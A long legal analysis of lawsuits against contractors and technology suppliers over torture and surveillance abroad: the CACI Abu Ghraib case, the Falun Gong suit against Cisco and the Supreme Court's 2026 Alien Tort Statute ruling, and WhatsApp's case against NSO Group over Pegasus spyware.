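The plaintiffs argued that CACI's interrogators had agreed with the guards to "soften up" detainees before questioning. They did not claim that any CACI interrogator had physically abused them. Anyone who joins such a conspiracy is legally responsible for what the other members do to carry it out, and an employer is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs. The men therefore had to prove that CACI's staff had made the agreement with the guards and that members of the conspiracy had tortured or degraded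 them, but not that anyone from CACI had ever met them.

Much of the evidence came from two Army generals who had investigated the prison after the abuse came to light. Major General Antonio Taguba found that Steve Stefanowicz, CACI's assistant site lead, "clearly knew his instructions equated to physical abuse." Major General George Fay described a sergeant using a dog to frighten a detainee while Stefanowicz gave directions from upstairs. Ivan Frederick, a former guard, testified that interrogators told the guards to strip detainees to get them to talk.

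A conspiracy claim can succeed where an aiding and abetting claim fails. The trial judge, Leonie Brinkema, withdrew the aiding and abetting claims from the jury, but the agreement still connected CACI to three men its staff might never have seen. The same theory would be hard to use against most AI suppliers, because selling software to an agency is not an agreement to abuse anyone. The risk is greater when a supplier's engineer works alongside officers. If he agreed with them to mark people for arrest without legal grounds, his employer could be liable for every arrest the officers made under the plan, even those made without consulting the software.

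### How CACI defended itself

CACI's main defence at trial was that it had lent its interrogators to the Army. An employer that borrows workers can be liable for their wrongs in place of the lender if it controls the work. During deliberations the jurors asked whether control meant "full control or some control." Judge Brinkema told them to decide whether the Army alone, or both the Army and CACI, had the power to control the interrogation work. The jury rejected the defence. It had heard testimony from CACI's site lead, who observed interrogations and said he would have stopped any in which he saw physical abuse.

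The *Yearsley* defence failed because the Fourth Circuit required proof that the government had authorised the specific conduct, and CACI argued only that the government had authorised its work in general. CACI also argued that the case involved military decisions that courts should not review. Judge Henry Floyd, who wrote the opinion, answered that courts may not second-guess whether a military decision was reasonable, but can decide whether it was lawful, and that torture is never lawful.

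Secrecy made it harder for CACI to defend itself but did not end the case. The government withheld the interrogators' names and the detailed interrogation plans, so CACI's witnesses testified by telephone under pseudonyms. Floyd agreed that this put the company at a disadvantage, because jurors could not see the witnesses' faces. But nine interrogators and interpreters still denied the abuse, and CACI showed the jury organisation charts and contract terms to support its claim that the Army was in charge.

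The contrast with *Jeppesen* is partly due to timing. Fisher had to predict what secrets a trial would expose, while Floyd was reviewing a trial that had already happened without exposing any. That gives courts a reason to wait before dismissing a case as too secret to try.

### CACI's attempt to make the United States pay

In 2018 CACI brought its own claims against the United States and 60 unnamed people as part of the lawsuit. It asked the government to reimburse or contribute to any damages, and alleged breach of contract. CACI argued that if soldiers had carried out the torture under military command, the government should bear at least part of the cost.

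The government claimed sovereign immunity. Brinkema was reluctant to accept that any government should be immune from claims over torture, and she refused to dismiss CACI's claim on that ground. She ruled for the government instead because CACI had earlier settled "all claims and disputes" with it over the contract work, and the settlement covered this claim. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit held that she should have accepted the immunity defence, because the Alien Tort Statute does not waive immunity and CACI had identified no other consent to be sued.

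CACI therefore faced the whole bill, while the CIA had promised to cover the psychologists' bill. Both companies had served the same government in similar programmes but under different contract terms, so a supplier that fears a suit has a strong reason to ask for an indemnity before it starts work. CACI argued that it should at least share the government's immunity so that it would not be left "holding the bag", a phrase the Supreme Court had used about private individuals who work for the government. Floyd replied that this concern does not help a contractor that is liable because it departed from its orders.

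### Sixteen years to a verdict

The case took so long partly because CACI contested it at every stage. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) counts more than 25 motions to dismiss and seven appeals. In August 2019 the Fourth Circuit dismissed CACI's attempt to appeal early over its immunity defence (*Suhail Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Inc*, 2019). The Supreme Court has since closed that route to other contractors in *GEO Group v. Menocal*.

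Changes in the law delayed the case against CACI by years. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the Alien Tort Statute does not normally reach conduct abroad, and the trial court dismissed the claims. The Fourth Circuit revived them in 2014 because of what CACI had done in Virginia. The trial court then dismissed the case as a political question, and the Fourth Circuit revived it again in 2016. In 2021 the Supreme Court tightened the rule on foreign conduct, so the judges had to consider that issue again.

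The men had originally sued under state law as well, for wrongs such as assault and battery. In its 2016 ruling, the court warned that some conduct that counts as battery might be an interrogation tactic the military could lawfully have approved, and that courts might be unable to review such conduct. As a result, the men dropped those claims and relied on the Alien Tort Statute alone.

The first trial, in April 2024, ended without a verdict because the jurors could not agree. That November a second jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages. In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld the award by two votes to one.

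### The comparison with piracy

Floyd gave three reasons why an American statute could apply to a prison in Iraq. First, the United States had complete control of Iraq's prisons when the abuse occurred, so Abu Ghraib counted as its territory for this purpose. Second, CACI's hiring of the interrogators and its mishandling of the abuse reports took place in the United States. Third, Floyd put torturers in the same class as pirates, whom courts have long treated as enemies of all mankind. Any nation may punish pirates because they operate beyond every nation's territory. Floyd reasoned that Iraq likewise had no government of its own in late 2003, so applying American law there offended no other sovereign.

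Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, dissenting, objected that no court had treated temporary military control of foreign soil as American territory under this statute, or exempted torture from the limit on claims over foreign conduct. He thought Congress should decide whether to allow such suits.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Cisco v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute. It left in place its earlier assumption that the statute allows suits over three wrongs known to eighteenth-century lawyers, namely attacks on ambassadors, violations of promises of safe passage, and piracy. Lawyers for the men suing CACI now argued that their claims corresponded to piracy because CACI, like a pirate, had pursued profit through cruelty, without any government's authority, in a place beyond any foreign sovereign's control. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco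 in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) pointed out that the judges themselves had spoken of "modern-day pirates" in March.

The same three judges withdrew their March opinion on August 28 and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The Fourth Circuit's unsigned order in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Inc* (2026) does not mention piracy, but Quattlebaum addressed it in a separate opinion. He wrote that the men had never pleaded piracy, and that piracy means robbery at sea. He argued that if torture on land were close enough, any modern human rights abuse would qualify and *Cisco* would have no effect. His argument about the definition is hard to answer. The lawyers' analogy explains why torture deserves the same condemnation as piracy, but the Supreme Court had preserved only a short list of old wrongs, however grave newer ones are.

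The reversal also ended CACI's claim against the United States, because there were no longer any damages to share. On November 30 the three men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, arguing that their case falls within what *Cisco* left open.

The dismissal is without prejudice, so it does not by itself stop the men from suing again on other grounds. The obvious claims to bring would be the ones they dropped. In April 2026 *Hencely v. Fluor* removed much of the protection courts had given military contractors against state-law suits. But the abuse happened 23 years ago, and CACI would certainly argue that the time limit for such claims has passed.

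### What the delay does to deterrence

A company deciding in 2003 whether to supervise its interrogators properly would have discounted a judgment that might arrive two decades later. Brinkema capped punitive damages at $35 million, based on CACI's estimated revenue from the work, and told the company it could offer proof of its profits to lower the cap, but it never did. The table shows how likely a $42 million judgment would have to be for its expected cost to exceed CACI's profit, if that profit was 10% of the revenue, or $3.5 million, and the company discounted future losses by 5% a year.

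| Years from the abuse to payment | Value of $42 million at the time of the abuse | Chance of paying that would cancel the profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $36.3 million | 10% |
| 10 | $25.8 million | 14% |
| 21 | $15.1 million | 23% |

The profit and the discount rate are invented, but the 21 years are the actual time between the abuse and the verdict. On these assumptions, the delay more than doubles how likely a contractor must be to pay damages before the work becomes unprofitable. Delay also makes it less likely that the contractor will have to pay. A verdict in 2012 could have become final long before *Cisco*, and each further year gave the Supreme Court another opportunity to change the law. Witnesses also forget, and the managers who made the decision may have left.

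A careful company might, however, fear the legal fees and publicity more than the judgment. CACI has paid lawyers for 18 years, whether it was winning or losing, and could not have avoided the publicity. But the fees also buy delay, which makes it rational for a contractor with enough money to keep fighting.

### Whether contractors or the military changed their practice

There is little sign that these suits changed what contractors do. After the March ruling, lawyers writing in Chambers warned companies working near combat that they would have to prove specific government authorisation to share the government's immunity. The warning suggests that the verdict worried the industry, but it does not show that any company retrained its staff or refused a contract. The court withdrew the ruling less than six months later.

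The government changed its interrogation rules before any of the three suits had produced a judgment against a contractor, and for other reasons. The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 limited the military to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual, and President Obama extended that limit to the CIA in January 2009. Later that year Congress barred contractors from interrogating the military's detainees, unless the defence secretary waives the ban. These changes followed the publication of photographs from Abu Ghraib, official investigations and a change of president. When Congress passed the ban, *Jeppesen* was still on appeal, *Al Shimari* was a year old, and nobody had yet sued the psychologists.

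The most direct official response to the contractors' legal risk was the CIA's agreement in 2007 to indemnify them, and the psychologists' contract ran for another two years. By contrast, a telephone company's unease about its legal position after 2005 had helped push the government into seeking a court order.

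## Cisco and China's Golden Shield

The Abu Ghraib detainees lost their verdict because of a Supreme Court ruling in a suit about police surveillance in China. In 2011, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued Cisco Systems, an American maker of networking equipment. They alleged that Cisco had designed much of the system that Chinese police used to find and detain them. In June 2026 the Court rejected their federal claims without deciding whether the allegations were true, and the case has never gone to trial.

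### What Cisco allegedly built

The Ninth Circuit detailed the allegations in a 2023 opinion, which Cisco (2025) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court. Cisco had asked for dismissal before either side presented evidence, so the judges had to assume the complaint's allegations were true.

According to the complaint, between 70 and 100 million people practised Falun Gong by 1999. That year the Communist Party called for a *douzheng* against them, a term the plaintiffs translate as "violent struggle," and created an agency called Office 610 to carry it out. The Party and the police wanted a system that could identify practitioners anywhere in the country from their internet use and collect information on their addresses, finances, contacts and families. Chinese engineers could not yet build one, so officials turned to Western companies. The project became known as the Golden Shield.

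Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, allegedly met President Jiang Zemin repeatedly from 1998 and explained how the company could help him control the internet. At trade shows in Beijing, Cisco allegedly handed out brochures that presented its services as useful for the *douzheng*. In 2001 the police chose Cisco to submit a high-level design for a national security network, and it later won several contracts.

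The plaintiffs say that staff in San Jose, California, did or directed much of the work. They allege that Cisco analysed practitioners' online behaviour and turned the patterns into a library of "signatures" that could identify individual believers. It allegedly added new signatures in regular software upgrades and connected the system to databases holding a "lifetime" profile of each practitioner, including records of past interrogations. It also allegedly trained Office 610 agents to use the technology and helped build a nationwide video surveillance network.

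Thirteen of the plaintiffs are Chinese nationals and one, Charles Lee, is a US citizen. They say the police identified them, or the relatives they represent, through the Golden Shield. They describe beatings with steel rods, shocks from electric batons and violent force-feeding, and one of the relatives died from a beating in custody. Several say interrogators used information the system had collected to make them renounce their beliefs. One man says his interrogators had his private emails and threatened his brother's job.

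Cisco denies that it sold anything of the kind. "We make switchers and routers," its lawyer Kathleen Sullivan told the Ninth Circuit, according to Daily Journal's *7 dissents as 9th Circuit revives case*. "We don't sell instruments of torture." Cisco presents itself as much like Alder, the hypothetical company that sells a general-purpose product on ordinary terms, while the plaintiffs describe a company closer to Cedar, which builds a tool to persecute a religious minority.

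Evidence from outside the lawsuit includes documents leaked in 2008, which showed that Cisco saw the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity, according to Sherman (2026) in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*. In a presentation that year, Cisco said its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. These documents suggest that some Cisco staff knew about the campaign and treated it as a selling point. They do not establish that engineers in San Jose wrote the signatures, or that police used them to find any particular plaintiff. Discovery could have produced design files and emails on both points, but the case never reached that stage.

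### Why the plaintiffs did not sue China

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (1976) makes foreign governments immune from suit in US courts unless an exception applies. The main exceptions cover commercial activity connected with the United States, injuries on American soil, and terrorism by governments on the State Department's list of state sponsors. None covers Chinese police torturing people in China. Chinese courts were not a realistic alternative because they answer to the Party that ordered the campaign.

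Individual officials are easier to sue in principle, if someone can serve them with papers while they are visiting the United States. Falun Gong members had already tried this with Chinese local officials in *Doe v. Qi* (2004). China sent a letter through the State Department urging the court not to hear the case. Even a plaintiff who wins is unlikely to collect money from an official who has gone home.

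### How the Alien Tort Statute became a human rights law

The Alien Tort Statute (ATS) dates from 1789, when Congress worried that the new country had no federal court for wronged foreigners. In 1784 a man had assaulted a French diplomat in Philadelphia, and the national government had no power to act. The statute covers "any civil action by an alien for a tort only" that breaks international law, but it does not specify which wrongs count, and few people used it for almost 200 years.

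In *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala* (1980), the federal appeals court in New York allowed a Paraguayan dissident's family to sue a former Paraguayan police official under the Alien Tort Statute for torturing the dissident's son to death. The family won a judgment of more than $10 million but never collected it. The case showed that foreigners could sue in American courts over torture abroad, and other victims then sued officials and, later, companies.

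The Supreme Court first interpreted the statute in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). It held that the ATS gives courts jurisdiction, meaning the power to hear a case, but does not itself create a cause of action. The Court nonetheless thought that judges in 1789 would have recognised claims for three offences listed by the English jurist William Blackstone, including piracy. It left judges a narrow power to recognise claims for modern equivalents. A plaintiff first had to show that the international rule was as definite and widely accepted as the rules against those three offences. The judge then had to consider whether creating the claim was wise, given its effect on foreign policy and the role of Congress.

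Later cases narrowed the statute further. In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), Nigerians accused the oil company Shell of helping their government commit abuses, and the Court held that the ATS does not cover conduct outside the United States. In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), the Court ruled out suits against foreign corporations. *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021) concerned children trafficked from Mali to work on cocoa plantations in Côte d'Ivoire. The Court held that general corporate decisions made in the United States do not make a case domestic, although five justices accepted that US companies could be defendants.

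After *Nestlé*, a plaintiff therefore needed a US company that had assisted in abuses from inside the country. Food and oil companies usually operate abroad, but a technology company can write software at home for a foreign police force. If the allegations are true, Cisco was close to the ideal defendant under what remained of the law.

### IBM and apartheid

Plaintiffs had brought a similar claim against a computer company once before. Starting in 2002, victims of apartheid sued dozens of companies that had done business in South Africa. They alleged that IBM had supplied computers and software that the government used to keep population records and produce identity documents that stripped Black South Africans of their citizenship.

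In *Khulumani v. Barclay National Bank* (2007), the appeals court in New York revived the suits and held that the Alien Tort Statute (ATS) covered aiding and abetting. In a separate opinion, Judge Robert Katzmann traced this kind of liability from the Nuremberg trials to the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda. But the same court later required plaintiffs to show that the supplier's purpose was to help the abuse. In 2015 it upheld the dismissal of the claim against IBM because the plaintiffs had alleged at most that IBM knew how the government would use its products.

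In the Cisco case, the Ninth Circuit held that a company is liable under international law if it knowingly gives help that has a substantial effect on the abuse, even if furthering the abuse was not its purpose. The court found the work in San Jose domestic enough to satisfy *Kiobel* and *Nestlé*, but it dismissed the ATS claims against Chambers and a second executive, Fredy Cheung, because the complaint did not tie their own actions closely enough to the United States. The Falun Gong plaintiffs might have passed even the stricter purpose test that defeated the case against IBM. A signature that detects only Falun Gong believers has few ordinary uses, unlike the identity documents in the IBM case, and the complaint quotes internal files in which Cisco allegedly pledged to serve the campaign's purposes.

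### Why courts may create no new claims

In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ended the power that *Sosa* had left to judges to create claims under the ATS, though it could have reversed on a narrower ground, such as the standard for aiding and abetting. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, began from *Sosa*'s premise that the ATS only gives courts jurisdiction. Any claim under it must therefore come from somewhere else, and in modern cases judges had been supplying it.

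Barrett argued that the Constitution leaves the creation of new claims to Congress, which can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of new liability and has express power to "define and punish" offences against international law. The Court had also become much stricter since *Sosa* about judges creating claims in other fields. It had held in *Egbert v. Boule*, the Border Patrol case, that one sound reason to defer to Congress is enough for a court to refuse to create a claim. Barrett wrote that such a reason always exists in ATS cases, because letting private people enforce international rules can have side effects abroad. The Torture Victim Protection Act (TVPA) provided a second reason, since Congress had already created a remedy for torture and set its limits.

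Barrett therefore concluded that the cases in which courts could properly create a claim under *Sosa* were "a null set," and that leaving the possibility open only misled plaintiffs. She left in place the assumption that foreigners can sue over Blackstone's three offences. Helping someone commit a wrong cannot give rise to a claim if the wrong itself does not, so the claims against Cisco failed without any analysis of its conduct.

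Justice Sotomayor, joined on this point by Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that the majority could not explain why judges may recognise claims for piracy but not for genocide. None of the three old claims appears in the text of the ATS either. Barrett answered that lawyers in 1789 thought judges discovered such claims in existing law, while modern judges would be making new ones. That explains why the old claims survived, but Sotomayor had evidence that the founders did not limit the statute to them. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, and the Attorney General both advised that foreigners could use it over incidents in which Americans had abducted slaves from Spanish Florida and French Haiti, though none of Blackstone's three offences covered those incidents.

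She also accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it, as did the law professor Steve Vladeck (2026) in *240. The Rise and Fall of the Alien Tort Statute*. Their criticism seems right. When the Court decided *Sosa* in 2004, it already knew that judges had become reluctant to create new claims, and it still decided that the ATS justified a small exception. In 2026 the majority gave that reluctance more weight.

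### The foreign-policy argument

The majority also reasoned that suits under the ATS nearly always involve foreign relations. To hold Cisco liable, an American court would have to find that Chinese officials had tortured people. Judge Christen of the Ninth Circuit had voted to dismiss for this reason, warning of serious consequences for the already difficult US-China relationship. The US government also supported Cisco, asking the Court in February 2026 to reverse (Kang, 2026, *Cisco Shouldn't Face Falun Gong Torture Suit, Feds Tell Justices*).

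Sotomayor answered that the United States had been making the same accusation in public for decades. The State Department had called China's treatment of Falun Gong "particularly abhorrent," Congress had condemned it, and the government had sanctioned Chinese officials. She doubted that a private suit against an American company would add much. China was not a defendant and had not objected, although it had objected in *Doe v. Qi*. Other governments have welcomed ATS suits. The Philippines urged an American court to hear claims against the estate of its former president Ferdinand Marcos, and Papua New Guinea supported a suit against the mining company Rio Tinto. South Africa first opposed the apartheid suits but told the court in 2009 that it was an appropriate place to hear them.

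These examples show that foreign-policy harm varies from case to case, so it is a weak reason for barring every suit. It was a better reason for dismissing the Cisco suit, because the executive branch, which conducts foreign policy, had asked the Court to dismiss it. Christen's narrower approach would have ended the case against Cisco and left the Abu Ghraib verdict to be upheld or overturned on other grounds.

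### Why the torture statute does not reach helpers

Lee could not use the ATS because he is an American, so he sued Chambers and Cheung under the TVPA. He could not have sued Cisco itself under that law, since the Supreme Court had held in 2012 that only human beings can be defendants. The TVPA applies to an individual who "subjects" someone to torture, and the question was whether this includes a person who helps a torturer.

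Eight justices concluded that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting. Barrett read "subjects" as requiring the defendant to cause the torture, and noted that Congress had not mentioned aiding and abetting. A similar omission had decided *Central Bank*. Under Barrett's reading, someone who orders torture can still be liable. Jackson and Kagan agreed with her reading of "subjects" but disagreed that Congress must always use the phrase "aiding and abetting" to create that liability.

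Only Sotomayor dissented. In her view, a company that fully equips a torture chamber subjects the victim to torture, and so does an informant whose information lets the torturer exploit the victim's weaknesses. She also pointed out that everyone accepted that a commander can be liable under the TVPA for failing to stop subordinates, even without taking part. The majority's reading has the odd result that a general who should have known about the torture is liable, while an executive who knew and helped is not. It is still the more natural reading of "subjects", because a commander has authority over the torturer and a supplier normally doesn't.

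### What the statute achieved while it lasted

Before the Court closed off this kind of suit, Christopher Ewell, Oona Hathaway and Ellen Nohle tried to measure what difference the Alien Tort Statute (ATS) had made. They collected every ATS suit with a published opinion between 1789 and June 2021, a total of 531 opinions in 300 disputes, and interviewed people who had taken part. They reported the results in *Has the Alien Tort Statute Made a Difference?* (2022) on Transnational Litigation Blog.

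| Outcome | Disputes | Share of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment for the plaintiffs on the ATS claim | 52 | 17% |
| Money judgment that no court later overturned | 25 | 8% |
| Money that plaintiffs appear to have collected, always in part | 6 | 2% |
| Settlement before a judgment on the merits | 33 | 11% |

Plaintiffs most often lost because the court found no violation of international law that they could sue over. Immunity was the next most common reason, which helps explain why victims turned to companies. After *Kiobel*, the main obstacle was that the harm had happened abroad, as it had in 220 of the disputes.

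These figures can be read as showing that the statute almost never led to payment. A company that studied the record would have concluded that it was unlikely to lose at trial and even less likely to pay the full award. The settlements, more than half of which were in suits against corporations, support a different reading. González Souto's *Through the ATS Door, Now What?* describes the $15.5 million that Shell agreed to pay after relatives of executed activists from Nigeria's Ogoni region sued it. Former participants also told the researchers that they valued exposing what had happened and having a court hear them more than money.

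Barrett cited the study's account of multimillion-dollar settlements to argue that ending the litigation would give defendants clarity. Sotomayor cited its total of 300 suits to argue that the statute had not flooded the courts, and she saw nothing wrong with companies agreeing to compensate victims.

Neither use shows whether the ATS deterred anyone. The database leaves out suits that ended before a judge published an opinion, so it probably undercounts settlements, and nobody can count the contracts that companies turned down for fear of a suit. Based on interviews, the researchers thought the litigation had perhaps encouraged companies to take human rights more seriously.

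A rough calculation suggests that settlement payments alone were too small to deter companies much. If a sued company had an 11% chance of settling, and settled for as much as Shell did, its expected payment was about $1.7 million. Companies may settle more often than other defendants, but even a 50% chance raises the expected payment to only about $7.8 million. For a firm of Cisco's size bidding on a national police network, legal fees and bad publicity would have been larger deterrents. Cisco allegedly pursued the Golden Shield contracts in 2001 even though plaintiffs were beginning to use the ATS against corporations.

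### What victims can still use

Hamilton (2026), in *Seeking Justice the Day After SCOTUS Killed the Alien Tort Statute*, argued that survivors still have other options, and the Falun Gong plaintiffs are already trying one. Their complaint also included state-law claims for assault, battery and false imprisonment, which the trial judge declined to hear after dismissing the federal claims in 2014. They now argue that the ATS itself gives federal courts the power to hear those claims, because they are foreigners suing over a tort that violated international law. If the statute is purely jurisdictional, as Barrett insisted, a state-law claim should satisfy it as well as one created by a judge.

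Cisco does not dispute that the statute's wording can cover state-law claims, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II*. Cisco argues that the plaintiffs raised the point too late, that the Supreme Court's decision rules it out, and that the Constitution does not let federal courts hear state-law claims on this basis. The plaintiffs say the Constitution does allow it, because a judge must first decide a federal question, whether the tort violated international law. The post, whose author joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, suggests a simpler answer that neither side gave. The Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes between foreign citizens and Americans, and most of the plaintiffs are Chinese citizens suing a California company.

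The plaintiffs have the stronger argument about the text. Both sides filed briefs on September 2, 2026, and the Ninth Circuit had not ruled by early December. If the court agrees with the plaintiffs, they will still have to persuade a judge to apply California law rather than Chinese law, and then prove that Cisco knowingly gave substantial help to the people who detained them. If they lose, they could sue in state court, where Cisco would probably argue that the time limit has passed.

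Federal trafficking law is more generous to plaintiffs than the TVPA because it allows suits against companies that knowingly benefit from a venture they knew or should have known was using forced labour. China has sent many Falun Gong members to labour camps, but a trafficking claim over the Golden Shield would face two obstacles. Congress added this kind of liability in 2008, after much of the alleged work on the project, and a plaintiff must show that the company took part in the venture. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that technology companies did not take part in a venture merely by buying cobalt that children might have mined.

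The Anti-Terrorism Act, the law at issue in *Taamneh*, is narrower. It could help American victims sue a company that sold surveillance tools to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a state force that the US has designated a terrorist organization, but not a company that sold them to China's police, which the US has not designated.

Ewell et al. observed that courts in Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and France have become more willing to hear claims over abuses abroad. In *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020), Canada's Supreme Court allowed Eritreans to sue a Canadian mining company over forced labour, and the company later settled. But a foreign court would first need jurisdiction over an American supplier, which is easier to establish if the supplier has a subsidiary or does the relevant work in that country.

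Congress could restore the claim. In *Nestlé USA, Inc. v. Doe and Cargill, Inc. v. Doe*, Hathaway (2021) had already urged it to legislate for abuses by US citizens and companies abroad. After *Cisco*, extending the ATS to foreign conduct alone would not be enough. Congress would also have to create the right to sue and expressly include those who aid the abuse. *Has the Alien Tort Statute Made a Difference?* (Ewell et al.) suggests requiring companies to investigate the human rights risks of their business. That might do more than damages, because it would apply before the sale.

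### Selling AI surveillance abroad

David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who had filed a brief in the case, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that the ruling had ended any effective examination of these claims under federal law. That is accurate for most private suits by foreign victims. Suppose a California company sells a foreign interior ministry an AI model that reads messages and camera footage and flags members of a banned religion. Its engineers retrain the model every month on the ministry's latest arrests, and the police torture some of the people it flags. Those people could have sued the company under the ATS after the Ninth Circuit's 2023 ruling, but they can no longer do so, even if they can prove that its executives knew about the torture.

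The executives would be safe from a TVPA claim too, unless one of them did something like ordering an interrogation. The company's main remaining legal risk would be a California tort claim for aiding false imprisonment. The model's logs could link a particular victim to a particular alert, a connection that the Falun Gong plaintiffs could only allege. The company would probably raise the foreign-policy argument again, objecting that the suit would use state law to judge a foreign government's acts.

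The federal government could still block the sale through export controls. In 2020 the first Trump administration promised a "principled stand" against the use of American technology to support China's "technology-enabled authoritarianism." But officials, not victims, decide when to enforce these controls, and officials have often wanted the sales to go ahead. A 2025 Associated Press investigation, which Sherman summarised, found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state, with encouragement from administrations of both parties.

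Cisco has paid for 15 years of litigation, but the plaintiffs have received no compensation so far. There is no sign that the suit changed how the Chinese police treated Falun Gong. If the complaint is right, American companies had the most influence around 2001, when China could not build the system without foreign help. If Cisco alone had refused, the contract might have gone to another Western firm, but a credible threat of liability against all such firms could have delayed the project. By the time the plaintiffs sued in 2011, the system was running, and Chinese companies could supply much of what the police needed next.

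## WhatsApp v. NSO Group: a spyware maker sued by a platform

WhatsApp, the messaging service that Meta owns, won a jury verdict against NSO Group less than six years after suing it, while Falun Gong members have spent 15 years trying to bring Cisco to trial. Like Cisco, NSO supplied foreign governments. The Israeli firm licenses spyware called Pegasus to police and intelligence agencies, which can use it to read a phone's messages, take screenshots and copy the contacts without the owner's knowledge. WhatsApp sued over what NSO had done to WhatsApp's own service, so it did not have to prove what the agencies had done to the people they were watching.

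### What NSO did to WhatsApp

In May 2019 NSO's technology exploited a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to attack about 1,400 devices. When one user calls another, WhatsApp's signalling server connects them and a relay server carries the data. The Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment* (2024) explains that NSO had built a modified version of the app, which it called the WhatsApp Installation Server. This program exchanged messages with the target's phone and collected details of its operating system and memory that an ordinary user could not obtain. It then used WhatsApp's servers to install Pegasus, even if the target did not answer the call.

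WhatsApp sued in federal court in California that October. Its main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking that also lets victims sue. It also sued under California's version of that law and for breach of its terms of service, which forbid users to reverse engineer the app or send harmful code. Judge Phyllis Hamilton dismissed a fourth claim, for interfering with WhatsApp's physical property.

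This choice of claims avoided several obstacles that had defeated other plaintiffs. Congress had written the right to sue into the CFAA, so WhatsApp didn't need the Alien Tort Statute, which the Supreme Court has since closed to most victims. WhatsApp accused NSO itself of breaking into its system, so it didn't have to prove aiding and abetting. WhatsApp's financial loss was the cost of investigating the attack and repairing the damage, which was small but easy to document.

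Suing the agencies would have been much harder. An American in Maryland had accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware, but in 2017 a federal appeals court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA) barred his suit. The court read the Act's exception for injuries on American soil as covering only wrongs that take place entirely in the United States, and Ethiopia had allegedly sent the spyware from abroad.

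### Why NSO could not use its customers' immunity

NSO argued that it had acted for foreign governments and should share their immunity. Until 1976 the State Department largely decided which foreign defendants had immunity, and diplomacy sometimes influenced its decisions. Congress passed the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA) to give the decision to judges. Forrest (2021) explained for the Ninth Circuit in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group Technologies* that NSO was not a "foreign state" under the Act, which includes a company only if it is an organ of the state or the state owns most of it.

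NSO relied instead on an older immunity that judges had developed for foreign officials. The Supreme Court had held in *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010) that the FSIA does not cover individual officials, so the older rules still apply to them. NSO argued that it deserved the same immunity because it acted as its customers' agent. Hamilton rejected this in July 2020 because a judgment against NSO would not enforce any rule against a foreign state.

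The Ninth Circuit upheld the district court's decision in November 2021 on a broader ground. Judge Forrest reasoned that Congress had specified which companies can have foreign sovereign immunity, and that a company outside the definition has none. Otherwise, a private firm might escape a suit over its commercial activities when a state-owned company, or the state itself, could not. She also noted that the State Department had never recommended this immunity for a foreign private corporation.

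NSO Group (2022) asked the Supreme Court to reverse, arguing that the rule would make it harder for the United States and other countries to hire contractors. That is a reasonable concern for a government whose contractors work all over the world. The US government nonetheless advised the Court not to take the case, though it did not endorse a rule that private companies can never have such immunity. The Court declined to hear the case in January 2023.

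Other federal courts need not follow the Ninth Circuit. In *Butters v. Vance International* (2000), the Fourth Circuit let an American security company share Saudi Arabia's immunity from a sex discrimination claim over a princess's guard detail. Forrest doubted that the reasoning in *Butters* had survived later Supreme Court decisions. NSO's immunity argument failed but delayed the case by about two and a half years, because a party claiming foreign sovereign immunity can appeal before trial. GEO Group could not appeal before trial on its *Yearsley* defence.

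### The ruling on liability

The lawsuit then centered on the Pegasus source code. In February 2024 Hamilton ordered NSO to disclose in full how the spyware worked, including how it extracted data from phones. Although Israeli law restricted what NSO could hand over, she found the information important enough to require anyway. NSO offered part of the code, but only for Israeli citizens to inspect in Israel. She called that "simply impracticable" for a lawsuit in California.

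As a penalty, Hamilton treated it as established that NSO had deliberately targeted WhatsApp's California servers. The evidence showed that NSO's code had passed through those servers 43 times in May 2019. Together, these findings supported her power to hear a case against an Israeli company and helped prove the claim under California law.

Judge Hamilton ruled for WhatsApp on all three remaining claims in December 2024. NSO argued that its messages had passed through WhatsApp's servers like any others and that it had taken information only from users' phones. Hamilton answered that the phones had sent some of that information back through WhatsApp's servers. NSO had also redesigned Pegasus to avoid detection after WhatsApp fixed the first flaw, and she thought this redesign was enough to prove intent.

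NSO also argued that its customers had collected the data. Hamilton rejected this defence because the CFAA also makes anyone who conspires to break it liable. By this reasoning, other suppliers that agree to help a customer hack can be liable even if the customer chooses every target. On the contract claim, she thought it common sense that NSO had to accept WhatsApp's terms to get the software it reverse engineered.

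### From $167 million to $4 million

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167.3 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter. The punitive award was 376 times the compensation. The Supreme Court has said that punitive awards above nine times the compensation will rarely satisfy the Constitution, and on October 17 Hamilton cut this one to that ratio (Kovacs, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, 2025). The final judgment was $4,447,190 (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025).

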